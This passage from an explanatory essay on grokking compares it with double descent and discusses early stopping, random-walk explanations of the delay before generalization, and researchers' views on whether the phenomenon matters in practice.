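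Double descent had also been found earlier. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to three decades before Belkin and colleagues' paper and shows it in a linear model. Early stopping may help explain why few people noticed it. Belkin and colleagues point out that practitioners usually end training once the estimated error on new data stops improving, which makes the peak hard to see.

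### Why grokking might be different

Validation loss in the division run also rose and then fell, which Power and colleagues call a double descent of the loss. But they suggest that grokking might be a distinct phenomenon, because the second descent came long after the training loss had become very small, tens of thousands of epochs later in some experiments, and because accuracy never got worse before it improved.

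| | Double descent during training | The division run |
|---|---|---|
| When the recovery begins | around the time the network fits its training data | about 100 times as many steps later |
| Held-out accuracy before the recovery | falls from a useful level | stays near chance |
| Wrong answers in the training data | usually needed for a clear peak | none |
| Held-out accuracy at the end | sometimes better than at its first high point | near perfect |

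The timing is the better reason for surprise, since accuracy near chance has little room to fall. An image network's accuracy can fall because the network learns a good deal about photographs before it starts to memorize wrong labels. The accuracy curves could therefore differ because of the task, even if the same process were at work in both cases.

Nakkiran and colleagues had proposed a general rule that covers training time. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training increases this number. When the number is close to the size of the training set, increasing it can raise error on new data, but when it is sufficiently larger, increasing it further should reduce that error.

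The division run fits this rule poorly, because validation loss kept rising long after the network had fitted its training equations. Nakkiran and colleagues present the rule as informal and say they cannot yet specify how much larger counts as "sufficiently" larger, so the run does not refute it. But the run shows that the rule gives little idea of how long a recovery might take.

Later researchers have argued that grokking and double descent are related. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that "they look kind of similar", and with colleagues he presented a paper in December 2023 claiming that they are aspects of the same thing. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this view by estimating how many parameters a network effectively uses on a given set of examples. In double descent, this number keeps rising for training data as networks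 get bigger, but falls for held-out data once they are big enough to fit the training set. The two numbers also diverged in experiments where held-out error kept falling after training performance was perfect, although different causes could still produce this shared pattern.

Some researchers doubt that double descent is real. Alicia Curth, also at Cambridge, argued with colleagues that it arises because the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that some alternative measures are defined through generalization error, so they could never show a double descent. It accepts part of the criticism, however. In Belkin and colleagues' main experiment with neural networks, small networks started from the weights of even smaller trained ones and large networks started from random weights, and the second descent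 began exactly where the method changed. (Belkin and colleagues also ran a version with random weights throughout, and report that double descent was still clearly visible.)

This dispute has little bearing on grokking, because the division graph plots accuracy against training time for a network with a fixed number of parameters. A better measure of complexity might help explain the late rise in accuracy, but the network still trained for most of a million steps before that rise.

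### What early stopping would have kept

Nakkiran and colleagues had already concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases. When it goes wrong in double descent, the harm is usually modest, because the network at the first low point in the error curve works reasonably well. In the division run, however, early stopping would have kept a network that answered held-out equations at about chance level.

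Waiting longer before stopping would not have been a practical solution. To reach the second descent, a stopping rule would have had to allow almost 100,000 steps of rising loss, about 1,000 times as many as the network had trained for before the loss began to rise.

### Earlier hints

Some practitioners already suspected that people stop training too soon. In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy published *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, which advised readers to "leave it training" because networks keep improving for an "unintuitively long time". He had once accidentally left a model running over the winter break and found in January that its results were state of the art.

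The story closely resembles the accident at OpenAI, but what Karpathy saw may not have been grokking. He doesn't name the task or say whether the model had fitted its training data, and nothing in the story suggests that it was doing badly before the break. A slow improvement from good to excellent would fit his account just as well. In the same guide, he recommends early stopping, to catch a model "just as it's about to overfit".

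Gwern's online reading list, *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, includes Karpathy's guide alongside the grokking papers. It also lists the 2021 paper "Knowledge Distillation: A Good Teacher Is Patient and Consistent," which is about training one network to imitate another. The "grok-like" curve of 2015 is a weaker precedent because it reflected trouble fitting the training data.

### The first reactions

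In the earliest written reaction in this literature, a blog post of 30 May 2021, dmm treated the result as an extension of double descent. On this view, a model generalizes well once it is much larger than necessary to fit its training data. Even a modest network is that large if the training set is tiny, and if the data describes the problem precisely, the network might find the exact solution.

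dmm saw a possible use in program synthesis, the automatic writing of software. A programmer can specify a small program by a few tests that it must pass, and the tests are then a small, precise training set. dmm called general claims of this kind premature, and the caution was justified. The division network saw half of all possible questions, whereas a program's tests usually cover a minute share of its possible inputs. Precise data was not enough even within the OpenAI experiments, since the networks could not learn x³ + xy² + y from 95% of its table.

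*Learning After Overfitting*, an undated DeepLearning.AI news summary that presents the work as new, also suggests that grokking may be the form double descent takes with small models and datasets. It further suggests that researchers had been "mistaken about the meaning of overfitting". It describes the experiments as a petri dish and asks whether the effect would appear in full-sized models.

The summary makes the result look more like double descent than it was. It reports that validation accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern Power and colleagues say they did not see. It also greatly understates how quickly the wait for generalization grows as the training set shrinks. It states that training on 30% as many examples took about 45% more steps, but in the S5 runs the wait grew by about that much for each percentage point removed from the training fraction.

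### A random walk among solutions

A random walk is one possible explanation for the delay before generalization. A network with many more parameters than it needs can fit its training data with many different weight settings, which can be pictured as a connected surface. Training first takes the network to a nearby point on this surface, where it has probably only memorized the training data. The randomness of the batches then keeps moving it in small steps along the surface until it happens to reach a region where the solutions also get held-out entries right.

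This account explains how validation accuracy can change while training accuracy stays perfect. It can also explain why weight decay helps. Weight decay confines the search to smaller weights, so if the solutions that generalize have small weights, the network has a smaller space to search. Decay towards the initial weights would then help less than decay towards zero, which is what happened on S5.

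Grokking is also linked to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical method in which a computer explores a set of possible answers by taking random steps. If grokking works the same way, better methods of exploring the surface should shorten the delay before a network generalizes. But if most of the surface consists of memorizing solutions, a network that moves across it at random should eventually leave the region of solutions that generalize, unless something, possibly weight decay, keeps it there.

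Power and colleagues' full-batch runs help test whether generalization depends on a random walk driven by batch noise, since these runs had no such noise. Some of them still generalized, but this is weaker evidence about long delays because the networks were trained on a large fraction of the data, and networks often generalize with little delay in that setting.

The random walk also requires a surface where the gradient of the training loss is zero. But the gradient usually stays nonzero even at perfect training accuracy, as it did during the delay before generalization in Tian and colleagues' full-batch run, so the weights can move far without batch noise.

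The spread of waiting times also tests this account. In its simplest version, the network has the same small chance of finding the good region at every step. The standard deviation of the waiting times would then equal their average, and among 20 seeds the slowest would typically take more than 50 times as long as the fastest. Jeong and colleagues found a far narrower range on S5, almost sixfold, and the times in most of Kataria's repeated runs varied even less. The delays in Manir and Rupa's first feed-forward network varied much more, which fits a random search better. A random walk that has to cover a long distance before it can succeed would also give less varied times than the simplest version.

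The progress inside the networks is harder to explain as a blind search. In 575-lab's run on addition modulo 113, one of the four circles was clean thousands of epochs before the network generalized. A blind search would not be expected to find part of the solution so early and keep it.

The account is probably right that networks move among solutions that fit the training data about equally well. But with weight decay, the movement looks more like a steady drift than a random walk. At most of the settings Xu tried, networks took a similar number of weight half-lives to generalize, and a random search would be unlikely to produce such consistent timing.

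### Surprise at the delay and surprise at the generalization

Training on half of the division table leaves 4,656 blanks, each with 97 possible answers. About 10^9,250 completed tables are consistent with the training equations. The training loss depends only on those equations, so it cannot distinguish the correct table from the others. The network nevertheless filled in almost all the blanks correctly.

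The network's generalization would need explaining even if it had happened within 1,000 steps. In their appendix on wrong training answers, Power and colleagues conclude that "generalization happening at all requires a non-trivial explanation". Zhang and colleagues had raised the same question with photographs, whereas researchers know the exact rule behind the algorithmic datasets.

Why a network generalizes at all is a separate question from why it generalizes so long after fitting the training data. Networks with larger training sets often generalize almost as soon as they fit the data, so there is little delay to explain, but the reason they generalize is still unclear. An explanation of the delay, such as the slow shrinking of the weights, may also leave open why the solution with small weights is the correct one.

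Early readers were surprised by different things. dmm was mainly struck by the exact solution, while Hattie Zhou of the University of Montreal and Apple, who was not involved in the work, was struck by the delay. "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" she asked in MIT Technology Review. But she said this in March 2024, after nearly three years of follow-up research, so her comment is poor evidence of how people reacted at the time.

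### The case that the surprise was overdone

Liu and colleagues argued from their grids of settings that the delay mostly reflects poor tuning. Researchers have spent many years tuning networks for photographs and far less time tuning them for operation tables. If that is why grokking shows up on tables, improving the settings would be a better way to get a working network than waiting for it to grok.

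In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) put grokking among the "edge cases", which challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely matter in practice. They point out that it usually appears on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the data grows. Researchers had produced it on other kinds of data by starting networks with greatly inflated weights, but attempts to observe it in realistic conditions had failed. They also cite Pope, who by 2023 was concerned that results from such simplified tasks would be biased and would not carry over to realistic ones.

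The original experiments support part of this. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest size that still allowed generalization, and the division run was deliberately an extreme case.

Jeffares and van der Schaar also argue that grokking often looks striking because researchers plot accuracy, and that graphs of the loss are less remarkable. Accuracy does hide gradual changes, but this argument works less well for the division run, where the loss curve is also remarkable because it rises for almost 100,000 steps before falling. Plotting the loss makes the run look more like double descent, but the delay is just as long.

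Even if good settings remove the delay, people do not always know which settings are good. Karpathy warns in his guide that neural network training "fails silently": a badly configured network usually trains without any error message but performs worse. Grokking is an extreme example. At step 50,000, it would have been hard to tell the division network from one that would never learn the rule, and only further training revealed the difference.

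The settings less easily explain why a network could find the rule at all, but this result may not extend far beyond arithmetic. Mikhail Belkin, who helped establish double descent, told Quanta Magazine in April 2024 that the discovery had been "very exciting and thought provoking". He also called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything neural networks do, and doubted that understanding how a network solves it would be enough to reveal the general principles behind generalization.

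Jeffares and van der Schaar see more value in what researchers learn while studying grokking than in explaining grokking itself. Their examples include better ways to measure a network's internal progress during training, and a more numerically stable replacement for the softmax function, which came from work on rounding errors in networks without weight decay. They also cite findings that some abilities, such as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, can keep improving after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off.
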